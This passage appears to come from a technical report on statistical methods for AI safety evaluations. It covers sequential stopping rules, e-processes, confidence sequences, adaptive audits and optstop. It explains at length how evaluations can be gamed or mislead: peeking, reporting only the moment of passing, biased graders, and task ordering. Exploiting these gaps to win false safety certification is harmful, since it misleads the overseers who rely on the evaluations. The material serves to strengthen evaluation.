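The developer who looked after 100 and 200 attempts had a 5.3% risk of false reassurance, mostly because the rule allowed a pass at 100 attempts with 1 failure. The repair is to stop at 100 only if there are no failures, and otherwise to continue and pass the agent at 200 with at most 4. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of no failures in 100 attempts is 0.95^100, or 0.59%. The chance of missing at the first look and passing at the second is 2.39%. The total is

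P(false reassurance) = 0.0059 + 0.0239 = 0.0298, or 3.0%.

Both standard spending functions lead to nearly this rule. At the halfway point, the Pocock type allows 3.1% error, which is too little for a pass with 1 failure because that would use 3.7%. The O'Brien–Fleming type allows 0.56%, just under the 0.59% that a pass with no failures uses, and moving the look to attempt 101 is enough to permit that pass. The final cut-off stays at 4 because a cut-off of 5 would exceed the 5% limit on its own. About two percentage points of the permitted error go unused because the developer cannot set a cut-off between 4 and 5.

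| True rate | Pass, one look | Pass, two looks, uncorrected | Pass, two looks, corrected | Corrected rule stops at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 37% |
| 2% | 63% | 67% | 64% | 13% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 8% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The corrected rule saves few attempts unless the agent is very safe. At a true failure rate of 1%, the developer needs 163 attempts on average, and at 2% about 187. Stopping at the fifth failure saves far more attempts when the agent is unsafe. An agent that passes at 100 attempts still has a misleadingly low observed failure rate, in this case 0%.

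### Pocock boundaries applied to 206 models

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied group sequential testing to model evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They replayed the records of 206 models from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that interpret both images and text. The leaderboard covers 31 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but the paper lists six in its data, with about 14,400 questions in total. The procedure starts with 600 questions and adds 100 at a time. After each batch, it calculates a score and a confidence interval using the Pocock spending function and software written for clinical trials.

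A user who accepts a margin of 2.5 points either side of the score needs only 20% of the questions. A margin of 3 points takes about 15%, 2 points about 30% and 1.5 points roughly half. When the team compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions, while those less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them.

Arviv and colleagues also report that their method distinguished 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. This comparison favors their method because it could go on to the full set when a pair was close, while the fixed sample could not. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. Stopping early saves many questions in clear cases, but close cases, which in safety testing are models near the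 limit, may need nearly the whole benchmark.

Arviv and colleagues offer six reasons to stop:

- a difference between two models reaches significance
- two models prove equivalent within a chosen margin
- the interval around a score becomes narrow enough
- a score is clearly above or below a threshold
- a meaningful difference has become unlikely
- further questions would add little precision

The threshold rule is the closest to a safety limit. The paper's stated assumptions are that the observations are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal, and the number of looks is fixed in advance.

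It adds that a user may in principle "stop for any reason" without losing the statistical guarantees. This is true at the planned looks. A group sequential design can supply an interval for every look, widened so that all of them together contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The interval is then reliable whichever look the user stops at, and for whatever reason.

The guarantee holds if a user stops for "any reason", but only at a look that was already planned, as the paper's third assumption implies. If a user plans five looks, finds nothing significant and carries on to ten with the same threshold of 0.0158, the error rate rises from 5% to about 7%. The guarantee also fails if promising results prompt an extra look. It covers the interval but not the score at its centre, which still tends to overshoot when a striking result ended the test run.

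### Repeated attempts at the same task

Evaluators who run each task several times cannot treat the attempts as independent, the way clinical investigators can usually treat patients. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this dependence by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between problems, had a median of 0.744.

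The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.744, the design effect is about 4, so 200 attempts carry roughly as much information as 50 independent ones. An agent could not pass the test in the running example on 50 attempts, because even a perfect record would occur 7.7% of the time at a true failure rate of 5%.

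Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of all possible tasks always provoke the forbidden action and the others never do. The developer draws 40 tasks and makes five attempts at each. The agent passes only if none of the 40 tasks provokes the action, which has a probability of 0.95^40, or 12.9%, instead of the 2.6% calculated for independent attempts. If the developer also uses the corrected two-look rule and finishes each task before starting the next, the risk of false reassurance rises to 36%, because the first 100 attempts cover only 20 tasks. Attempting all 40 tasks once before repeating any lowers the risk to 12.9% again.

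The independence assumption therefore affects the order of the attempts as well as the arithmetic. It also affects the spending function, which measures progress by the information collected so far. At the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues found, running every problem once already provides about 80% of the information about new problems that running every problem five times would.

The safest remedy is to count tasks rather than attempts. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, repeatedly draws 15 tasks at random with replacement, keeps each task's five results together, and takes the interval from the spread of the recalculated scores. Intervals that treat each attempt as separate are typically about 1.5 times narrower. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, such intervals were about half as wide as they should have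 been for predicting performance on new problems, but twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the same 99 problems. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the score is about new problems or only the ones tested.

Developers don't always give readers enough information to make the correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers can't calculate what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. Prompts may also resemble each other if their writers used the same template. With 25 prompts per template, even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

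### Many evaluations at once

Developers usually test for more than one danger. Suppose a developer runs 20 evaluations, each with the corrected two-look rule. Whether the evaluations need a further correction depends on what the developer wants to claim.

If the developer claims that the model meets every limit only when it passes all 20 evaluations, no correction for multiple testing is necessary. If that claim is false, the model breaches at least one limit, and it has at most a 3.0% chance of passing that evaluation. But if the developer announces each pass separately, a model exactly at the limit in all 20 areas has about a 45% chance of at least one false pass, assuming that the results are independent. Similarly, a critic who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and publishes any breach has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the true rates are all just inside the limit.

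The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25%. The cut-off in the running example falls from 4 failures to 2, and an agent with a true rate of 2% now passes 24% of the time instead of 63%. An agent can also no longer pass at the look at 100 attempts, because even a perfect record there uses 0.59%, which is more than the 0.25% allowed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for 40 comparisons between models, the correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.11.

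Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and limits the same error. It compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested whether each of seven candidate rules had a loss rate below 2.5%. The largest p-value, 0.040, passes under Holm's method, which compares it with 0.05, but fails under Bonferroni's, which compares all seven with about 0.007. The choice of correction changed which rule the analysis selected. Evaluators therefore need to prespecify the correction along with the looks.

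A third approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, controls the expected share of announced findings that are false. It is more lenient, so it suits screening for possible problems better than certifying that a model is safe. When samples are small and several confidence intervals must all hold at once, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's.

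A study that combines repeated looks with multiple tests must correct for both together. Medical researchers often test a secondary outcome only if the primary one has succeeded. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* explains that even then, the total error stays within its limit only if each outcome has its own group sequential boundary. Arviv and colleagues compared models in pairs and acknowledge that this calls for further correction, but they leave it out for simplicity.

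### Rare failures

According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), standard boundaries assume that the test statistics at successive looks follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations that depend only on how much information each look contains. The approximation works well when there are many failures and many successes, but safety tests often produce almost no failures.

The normal approximation is already poor in the running example. At a true failure rate of 5%, 100 attempts produce 5 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The O'Brien–Fleming type boundary at the halfway point requires a result 2.54 standard deviations below the average, or −0.5 failures, which is impossible. Yet the exact calculation shows that the probability of zero failures is only slightly above the permitted error.

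The remedy is to add up the binomial probabilities directly, as in the repaired rule. Inao and Yokota (2023), in *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint*, do something similar for trials in rare cancers, where all patients receive the same treatment and either respond or don't. They fix the number of responders needed for success and check the results after every patient. The negative binomial distribution gives the exact chance of reaching that number by a given patient, so they need no normal approximation. In their simulations, the design needed about as few patients on average as conventional two-stage and spending-function designs.

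Exact calculation cannot make up for too little data. If the limit on the failure rate is 5%, an agent needs at least 59 attempts without a failure to pass an uncorrected test at the 5% significance level. Kaur's corresponding figures for rarer harms are 299 attempts for a rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in that analysis has 2,100 prompts. With a suite of that size and a limit of 0.1% or lower, an evaluator could stop early because of failures but could not justify a pass at any look.

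## Methods that stay valid at any stopping point

Some methods stay valid even if a developer checks the results after every attempt and stops at any moment, for any reason. A spending function is less flexible. It lets a developer move a planned look at the results, but not add one because the last result was promising. It also helps little when a test run ends for an unforeseen reason, as AISI's did in July 2026. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the central idea of the more flexible methods to Jean Ville's 1939 work on gambling, but says it remained a small niche until about 2017.

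### Testing as betting

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if the agent took the forbidden action in 5% of attempts. A gambler who believes the agent is safer starts with $1, bets on each attempt before seeing the result, and carries the whole fortune forward to the next bet. If the true rate is 5%, no strategy for betting or stopping makes money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the bookmaker's rate is wrong, and its size measures the strength of that evidence.

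An e-process is the mathematical version of the gambler's fortune. It is a running quantity E₁, E₂, and so on that is never negative and depends only on the results so far. If the hypothesis under test is true, it also satisfies

expected value of E at time τ ≤ 1

for every stopping time τ, meaning any rule for ending the test run that uses only what has already happened. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the quantity ever becomes large:

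P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

For an error rate of 5%, the threshold 1/α is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. The average final fortune is then at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. Since that average cannot exceed 1, the probability cannot exceed 1/20. The inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching the threshold, so the error rate stays at or below 5% however often anyone checks the results.

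### A bet on a 1% failure rate

In the running example, the developer might bet that the agent's failure rate is 1%. After each attempt, the developer multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at a rate of 1%, divided by its probability at 5%:

- a clean attempt multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042
- a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2

Statisticians call this ratio a likelihood ratio. Ramdas and colleagues show that no other bet grows faster on average (in logarithms) if the true rate is 1%.

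The developer accepts the safety claim when the product reaches 20. With no failures, this takes 73 attempts (ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 72.6), compared with 59 for a fixed test that allows no failures. Each failure divides the product by five, which takes about 39 more clean attempts to offset. The earliest possible pass is therefore at attempt 73 with no failures, 113 with one, 153 with two and 193 with three. After 200 attempts, the product is 27 with three failures but only 5.2 with four, so an agent with four failures does not pass at that point, although a fixed test of 200 attempts would allow four. That agent may still have passed earlier, for example if its first 73 attempts were clean, and that pass stands.

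The developer must rule out every failure rate of 5% or more. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier per attempt is

(1 − p) × 0.99/0.95 + p × 0.2 = 1.042 − 0.842p

This equals 1 when p is 5% and is smaller when p is higher (0.975 at 8%, for example). The evidence therefore does not tend to grow if the true failure rate is one the developer has to rule out, so Ville's inequality applies to every such rate. The argument uses no normal approximation, so it also works when failures are rare.

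The table gives the chance of a pass at some point in 200 attempts, with the earlier figures for comparison.

| True rate of the forbidden action | One look, at 200 | Ordinary test after every attempt | Bet on 1%, checked after every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 78% | 56% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| 8% | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

If an agent's true rate is 5%, the bet's risk of false reassurance stays below 5% even if the test run never ends, but safe agents pass a little less often. An agent with a true rate of 1% passes 90% of the time instead of 95%, though testing it takes 112 attempts on average, compared with 163 under the corrected two-look rule.

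The bet also solves the problem of the engineer who checks a dashboard after 100 attempts. The 5% limit holds whatever the engineer would have done after a different result. Outsiders therefore don't need to know what that would have been, though they still need to know that the developer chose the bet in advance.

### Choosing the bet

A developer who wants to finish quickly might bet on a failure rate of 0%. Each clean attempt then multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, so the evidence reaches 20 after 59 clean attempts, the same number as in the fixed test. But a single failure multiplies the evidence by zero, and later clean attempts cannot restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

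If the gambler bets on 1% and the true rate is above about 2.5%, the gambler loses more on failures than they win on clean attempts, so the evidence tends to shrink. An agent with a true rate of 3% is within the limit but will probably never pass, however long the developer keeps testing.

Splitting the money between several bets solves this. A developer who puts half on a failure rate of 1% and half on 3% uses the average of the two fortunes as the evidence. An agent with no failures then needs 86 attempts to pass instead of 73, but an agent with a true failure rate of 3% will eventually pass, typically after several hundred attempts. The developer must fix the split before seeing any results. Later bets may depend on earlier results, but a developer who tries ten bets on the finished data and reports the best one loses the guarantee.

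A critic who wants to prove a breach can bet in the other direction, for example on a failure rate of 10%. Each failure then doubles the evidence, and each clean attempt multiplies it by 0.947. After 100 attempts the critic needs 12 failures, compared with 10 in a test whose length was fixed in advance.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence interval, like an ordinary p-value, allows only one look. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, and so on that satisfies

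P(Cₜ contains the true rate at every time t) ≥ 1 − α

To build a confidence sequence, an evaluator bets against each possible failure rate separately. After each attempt, the interval consists of the rates against which the evidence is still below 1/α.

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 4 failures in 200 attempts, the ordinary 90% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.5%. A developer who spreads each bet evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% gets an interval from 0.2% to 7.5%. Concentrating the bets on rates of a few per cent (using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 50) narrows it to between 0.4% and 5.6%, which still includes the limit of 5%.

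This protection matters more the more often people check the results. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, and checked the rankings 200 times during each run. Ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks were wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the statistical test used to build them. Intervals built from e-processes were wrong at some point in 1.6%. With a single planned check, the ordinary intervals were wrong less than 4% of the time, so the repeated checks caused the higher error rates.

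Khosravi and Huo also tested whether their method establishes fewer differences between models than fixed-sample methods do, using the records of real models on six benchmarks. At one planned look halfway through, their method established at least as many differences between the top twenty models as the best fixed-sample method on five of the benchmarks, and trailed by four percentage points on the other. Fixed-sample methods establish more at earlier planned looks. A developer who is sure of looking only once or twice can therefore do better with planned boundaries.

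### Audits that search for faults

So far, the order of the tasks has not depended on the results. But many testers try a few cases, notice a weakness and then look for more cases like it. Because they are looking for failures, the resulting failure rate is not a useful measure of average behaviour. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a search can establish, even with as few as 10 to 50 cases.

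In this audit, a fault is a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use, such as 5%, and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. The audit tests two hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no such group exists, so rejecting it means that the model has a fault. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search method will settle on a faulty group within a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means only that the model has passed this particular audit.

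Both tests are bets of the kind described above, and each rejects when its evidence reaches 20. To bet against the model, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the score will be low. If every group meets the threshold, this bet loses or breaks even on average, whichever group the auditor picks. The auditor can therefore use earlier results to decide which group to pick next.

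An audit that finds no faults doesn't show that the model has none, because the auditor may have searched badly. For example, an auditor who tests only biology questions will never find a fault in chemistry. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that passing the audit does imply the absence of faults if the search strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a faulty group exists, the groups the auditor selects eventually score below the threshold. Even then, the guarantee holds only as the budget grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give the number of cases needed for a particular model, so it can't be used to conclude from a short audit that a model has no faults.

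An auditor can report a fault as soon as the evidence reaches 20, but cannot validly report a pass before using up the budget. Two auditors could make identical choices until then, with only one going on to find a fault, and no test could tell them apart beforehand. An interim report that an audit "has found no faults so far" therefore gives little statistical support for a pass.

In the experiments, how well an audit worked depended heavily on what the auditor knew and how they chose questions. The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA and simulated a model with a weakness in chemistry. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and the model's accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the severe version to 60–77% in the mild one. The researchers simulated each audit 100 times, with at most 250 questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was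 could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who learned from the results as they went needed more questions, but did much better than those who followed a fixed plan, which had little power to find the weakness and frequently let the faulty model pass.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% and was below the threshold in 11 categories. A test of average accuracy would therefore have missed the weak categories. The adaptive auditor learned to sample them more often, and the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84.

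### Using the records of earlier models

Evaluators usually have the results of earlier models on the same questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses these results to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly. It then uses the predictions to help set the bets and choose the next question.

This would be dangerous if the result depended on the predictions being right. One of their two methods avoids the problem by correcting the predictions with each answer. If the benchmark has N questions, the estimate from one answer is

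average prediction + (actual score − predicted score) / (N × probability of choosing that question)

If the predictions are too optimistic, actual scores fall short of them. Because the questions are chosen at random, the corrections cancel this error exactly on average. The confidence sequence therefore stays valid even when the predictions are bad, though it narrows more slowly.

Hsu and Shekhar tested the approach on simulated models answering up to 500 questions. No single rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and choosing them uniformly at random often did about as well as more elaborate rules. The records helped least when the new model differed most from earlier ones, as with one simulated model that had an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 26% for the historical models. This is discouraging for safety evaluation because the models that most need testing are often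 the least like their predecessors.

The theory covers every possible accuracy, but the published algorithm checks only a grid of values, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that the intervals it produces are not strictly valid in general.

### Is the new version better, worse or unchanged?

A developer who changes a model late in testing needs to know whether the change made a difference. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, offer a method called SOLD for deciding this. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. The update is an improvement if the change in accuracy is above a chosen tolerance, a deterioration if it is below minus the tolerance, and negligible in between.

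SOLD runs four bets at once, one in each direction at each end of the tolerance range. Each bet must reach 40 rather than 20, which limits its chance of error to 2.5%. If the true change is negligible, for example, the developer could wrongly declare either an improvement or a deterioration, so the total chance of error is at most 5%, no matter when labelling stops.

Human labels are expensive, so SOLD also uses a language model as a judge. The judge predicts the outcome for every prompt. These predictions guide the choice of prompts to label, and the human labels correct the judge's errors as in Hsu and Shekhar's method. Zhou, Xie and Liu show that labeling mainly the prompts about which the judge is unsure can backfire. If the developer rarely labels the prompts on which the judge is confident, a single label that contradicts the judge has a large effect. Every bet must then be small enough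 to withstand such a label, even if none appears.

The researchers replayed four model updates on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and two tolerances. Random labelling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD on average, random labelling with the judge's help needed 1.36 times as many, and labelling where the judge was unsure needed 9.5 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 9,600 runs. In simulations with the true change exactly at the tolerance, where mistakes are most likely, SOLD made one wrong decision in 5,000 runs. That result makes SOLD look slightly more reliable than it is, because most of those runs labelled every relevant prompt before reaching a decision.

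The method measures accuracy, but a developer could use the same scoring for safe and unsafe responses. It requires responses from the new version, so a developer can't use it to apply an old result to an untested model. Ten updates in a row could also each make a model slightly worse, with each decline within the tolerance and correctly counted as negligible, even though the total decline was large. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a much earlier one.

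### Where the guarantee ends

Anytime-valid methods remove the error that comes from choosing when to stop. They still rely on assumptions about how the evaluator collected the results. If a test stops early because the system passed, the observed failure rate is also probably lower than the true rate.

The betting argument holds even when attempts are not independent, as long as the hypothesis implies at least a 5% chance of failure on the next attempt, whatever has happened so far. Repeated attempts at one task can violate this condition. Suppose again that 5% of tasks always provoke the forbidden action and the others never do, and that the developer makes five attempts at each task before starting the next. After one clean attempt at a task, the other four are certain to be clean, so the gambler wins four bets without risk. The first 73 attempts cover only 15 tasks, and the chance that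 none of these tasks provokes the action is 0.95^15, or 46%. The risk of false reassurance is then 46% instead of 5%. The developer can avoid this problem by counting only one bet per task.

Tasks should be run in random order, but the mix of tasks also matters. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, points out that the mix an evaluator samples may differ from the mix users will bring. The evaluator can correct for this by giving more weight to results from under-sampled groups, but large weights widen the confidence sequence. Requiring a separate guarantee for each group widens it further. In a simplified case with four equally important groups, an overall interval built from four separate ones is at least twice as wide as one from pooled data, and reaching the same precision takes at least four times as many attempts.

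A more basic problem arises if the model changes during testing. When the evidence reaches 20, the developer can reject the hypothesis that the failure rate was 5% or more throughout the test run. But if the developer replaced the model halfway, most of that evidence may have come from the old version, and the new one may fail more often. *CELEUS* (2026), another evaluation method based on e-processes, explicitly assumes that the result for each item stays fixed throughout.

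*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) presents software for certifying AI agents that kept the error within the limit when the agents did not change. In 8,000 simulated sequences with a success rate exactly at the limit of 80%, the worst rate of false certification was 4.7%. In an extreme case from another test, an agent earned its certificate at the 14th task and then failed 340 times in a row, but the certificate remained valid. This is mathematically correct because Ville's inequality limits how often the evidence ever reaches the threshold, and later failures cannot undo that. Anyone who saw the full record would conclude that the certificate was a rare mistake or that the agent had changed, but a developer who reports only the moment of passing hides that record.

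A bet also cannot detect a biased grader. Suppose an agent takes the forbidden action in 8% of attempts, but the grader misses half of these failures at random. The recorded failure rate is then 4%, and the agent's chance of passing within 200 attempts rises from 0.3% to 11%. If the grader misses three quarters of the failures, the recorded rate is 2% and the chance of passing is 56%. More attempts make this worse, because evidence for the false claim then keeps growing. SOLD can use a biased judge only because human labels correct it, so if the human labellers share the judge's bias, the error stays in the result.

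## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who wants an accurate score rather than a verdict on a safety limit can use precision-based stopping. The evaluator chooses an interval width before the first attempt, then continues testing until the interval around the score is that narrow, whether the score is good or bad.

Precision-based stopping usually distorts conclusions less than stopping on a favourable verdict, because a lucky result doesn't necessarily end the test run. If the measurements are normally distributed and the evaluator knows how much they vary, the width depends only on the number of attempts, so the results have no influence on the stopping point. With pass-or-fail outcomes they have some. The usual formula for the width of a 90% interval is

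W = 2 × 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed failure rate and n the number of attempts. An evaluator who wants an interval five points wide therefore needs the following numbers of attempts.

| Observed failure rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,082 |
| 40% | 1,039 |
| 5% | 206 |
| 2% | 85 |
| 0% | 0 |

If the true failure rate is 50% and the evaluator happens to observe 40%, the run ends only 4% sooner. But if the true rate is 5% and the evaluator happens to observe 2%, the run ends after fewer than half as many attempts. Observing too few failures by chance therefore still shortens the test when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing.

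### A clean streak looks precise

The last row of the table is absurd. After a single clean attempt the formula gives a width of zero, and it goes on giving zero until the first failure. Suppose an agent has no failures in 20 attempts. The exact 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a streak this clean would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

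The agent in the running example could easily be over the 5% limit, because an agent exactly at that limit gets through 20 attempts without a failure 36% of the time.

Exact intervals remove the absurdity, but the result still depends on luck. Suppose the developer stops when the exact 90% interval is less than five points wide, and passes the agent if the whole interval is below 5%. With no failures, the test run ends at attempt 59 and the agent passes. With one failure, it ends at attempt 92, one attempt too early to pass. Runs with more failures also end too early, so the agent passes only if it has no failures in its first 59 attempts.

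An agent with a true rate of 5% does this 4.8% of the time. That is above the 2.6% for a single check after 200 attempts, but well below the 11.7% for a developer who checks for a pass after every attempt. This stopping rule distorts the estimate more than the verdict. If the true rate is 2%, the average observed rate is about 1.5%, and 30% of test runs end with an observed rate of zero.

The same thing can happen within a single task. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to its evaluation software Inspect, says a common use of early stopping is to skip a task's remaining repetitions after consistent results. If an agent misbehaves on a task one time in ten, it will behave well in all of the first three repetitions 73% of the time.

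### How optstop decides

AISI's tool for precision-based stopping, optstop, uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true rate before any data arrive. It then combines the prior with the data to get the posterior, an updated set of probabilities. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability.

The tool has two stopping rules. The precision rule ends sampling when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, five points by default. The stabilisation rule ends it when the width has almost stopped shrinking, which can happen while the interval is still wide. Both rules apply to the repetitions of each task and to a whole group of tasks. AISI explains that if neither rule is met, the group runs to its full planned budget.

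For pass-or-fail scores, a hierarchical model combines the tasks. Each task i has its own success rate θᵢ, and the model assumes that

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ,

where μ is the level of a typical task, σ measures how much tasks differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The number of successes on each task then follows a binomial distribution. Tasks with few repetitions borrow information from the others, so their estimates move towards the group average, while tasks with many repetitions stay close to their own results. This is useful when some tasks stop earlier than others.

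The resulting interval describes the tasks in the test better than it describes new ones. Pilditch simulated groups of 20, 50 and 100 tasks with ten repetitions each, and found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall partly to small samples. But the model estimates the average rate for the tasks in the test, and in this simulation the choice of tasks accounts for half the variance of the score. An interval that leaves out that half of the variance should contain the population rate about 82% of the time, close to Pilditch's result.

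Pilditch also added a rule for rare successes, since a single success can show that a model has a dangerous capability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target effectively becomes a one-point target. In a test on synthetic data with a success rate of about 1%, sampling without this rule stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate in the data. With the rule, it stopped after 910 attempts with an estimate of 0.8%. However, Pilditch had set the rule to apply below 10% for this test. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold of 1%, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop.

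The caution applies only to scores near zero. An agent that rarely takes a forbidden action gets extra attempts if the evaluator records that action as a "success", but not if the evaluator records safe behaviour as the success, because the same agent then scores above 99%. The model also restricts each task's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't establish that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

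### What the nine settings covered

Pilditch's main test combined each of three kinds of score (pass-or-fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous) with each of three levels of performance. Eight of the nine resulting settings had 200 tasks and the other had 198, all with 10 repetitions. The software ran every planned attempt and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early score with the full one.

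The pass-or-fail settings used difficult mathematics problems from MATH, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and general knowledge questions from MMLU. The other six used WritingBench, a set of writing assignments, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 limited to short, medium or long answers. None of the settings tested dangerous behaviour. The lowest success rate in the pass-or-fail settings was about 5%, so the extra caution never took effect.

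Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail scores and were greatest for continuous scores, which carry more information per attempt. The early score differed from the full one by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Some agreement was inevitable because the full run includes the early attempts. The comparison is still useful for checking whether a model answers about half of a set of science questions correctly, but an error of two points could change the verdict when the safety limit is 5%.

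Optstop's largest reduction in attempts, in one writing setting, is also the most worrying for safety testing. It would have stopped after 54 attempts, each at a different task, and never run the other 146 tasks. That is enough to estimate an average, but if one of the 200 tasks reliably provoked a dangerous action, the run would have a 73% chance of missing it.

### Why a Bayesian may ignore the stopping rule

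Pilditch justifies optstop partly by the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping a test doesn't affect the evidence in the data. The argument for this principle uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible true rate. Its first premise is that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about the true rate, so results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant.

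The second premise is that the stopping rule doesn't change how the likelihood varies with the true rate. Suppose an agent has 4 failures in 200 attempts, the last of them on attempt 200. One developer planned 200 attempts, and another planned to stop at the fourth failure. Their likelihoods are

C(200, 4) × p⁴(1 − p)¹⁹⁶ and C(199, 3) × p⁴(1 − p)¹⁹⁶.

The two expressions differ only in a constant, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. If both developers start with the same prior, they reach the same posterior, so the stopping rule is irrelevant. However, the first developer's p-value is 2.6% and the second's is 0.9%, although their records are identical.

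*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains the cancellation intuitively. Optional stopping makes certain data, such as a p-value just below the threshold, especially likely under both hypotheses. The cancellation requires that the decision to stop depend only on the recorded data, so it fails if an engineer stops the run because of something they saw the agent do elsewhere and didn't record.

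On this view, it doesn't matter what the engineer who checked the dashboard would have done after a different result. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in 1963 that researchers may properly collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven" (quoted in Sanborn and Hills, *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*).

### Error rates still rise

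Mayo rejects the first premise. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, she argues that a claim lacks support if little has been done to find its flaws. A procedure that would often produce a favourable result even if the claim were flawed is a poor way of finding them, and the likelihood of the observed data does not show how often that would happen. Mayo adds that people who audit AI already reason this way when they object to a company trying many measures of fairness and reporting the one that makes its system look good.

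*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) shows that a Bayesian stopping rule can have exactly the same error rate as peeking with an ordinary test. This happens when two versions of a product are compared using a flat prior, and the test stops once the posterior probability of an improvement reaches a threshold. The result is almost the same in the running example. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and announces a pass when the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5% reaches 95%. The agent then passes exactly one attempt earlier than it would under an ordinary test repeated after every attempt. If the true failure rate is 5%, the risk of false reassurance within 200 attempts is 12.2%.

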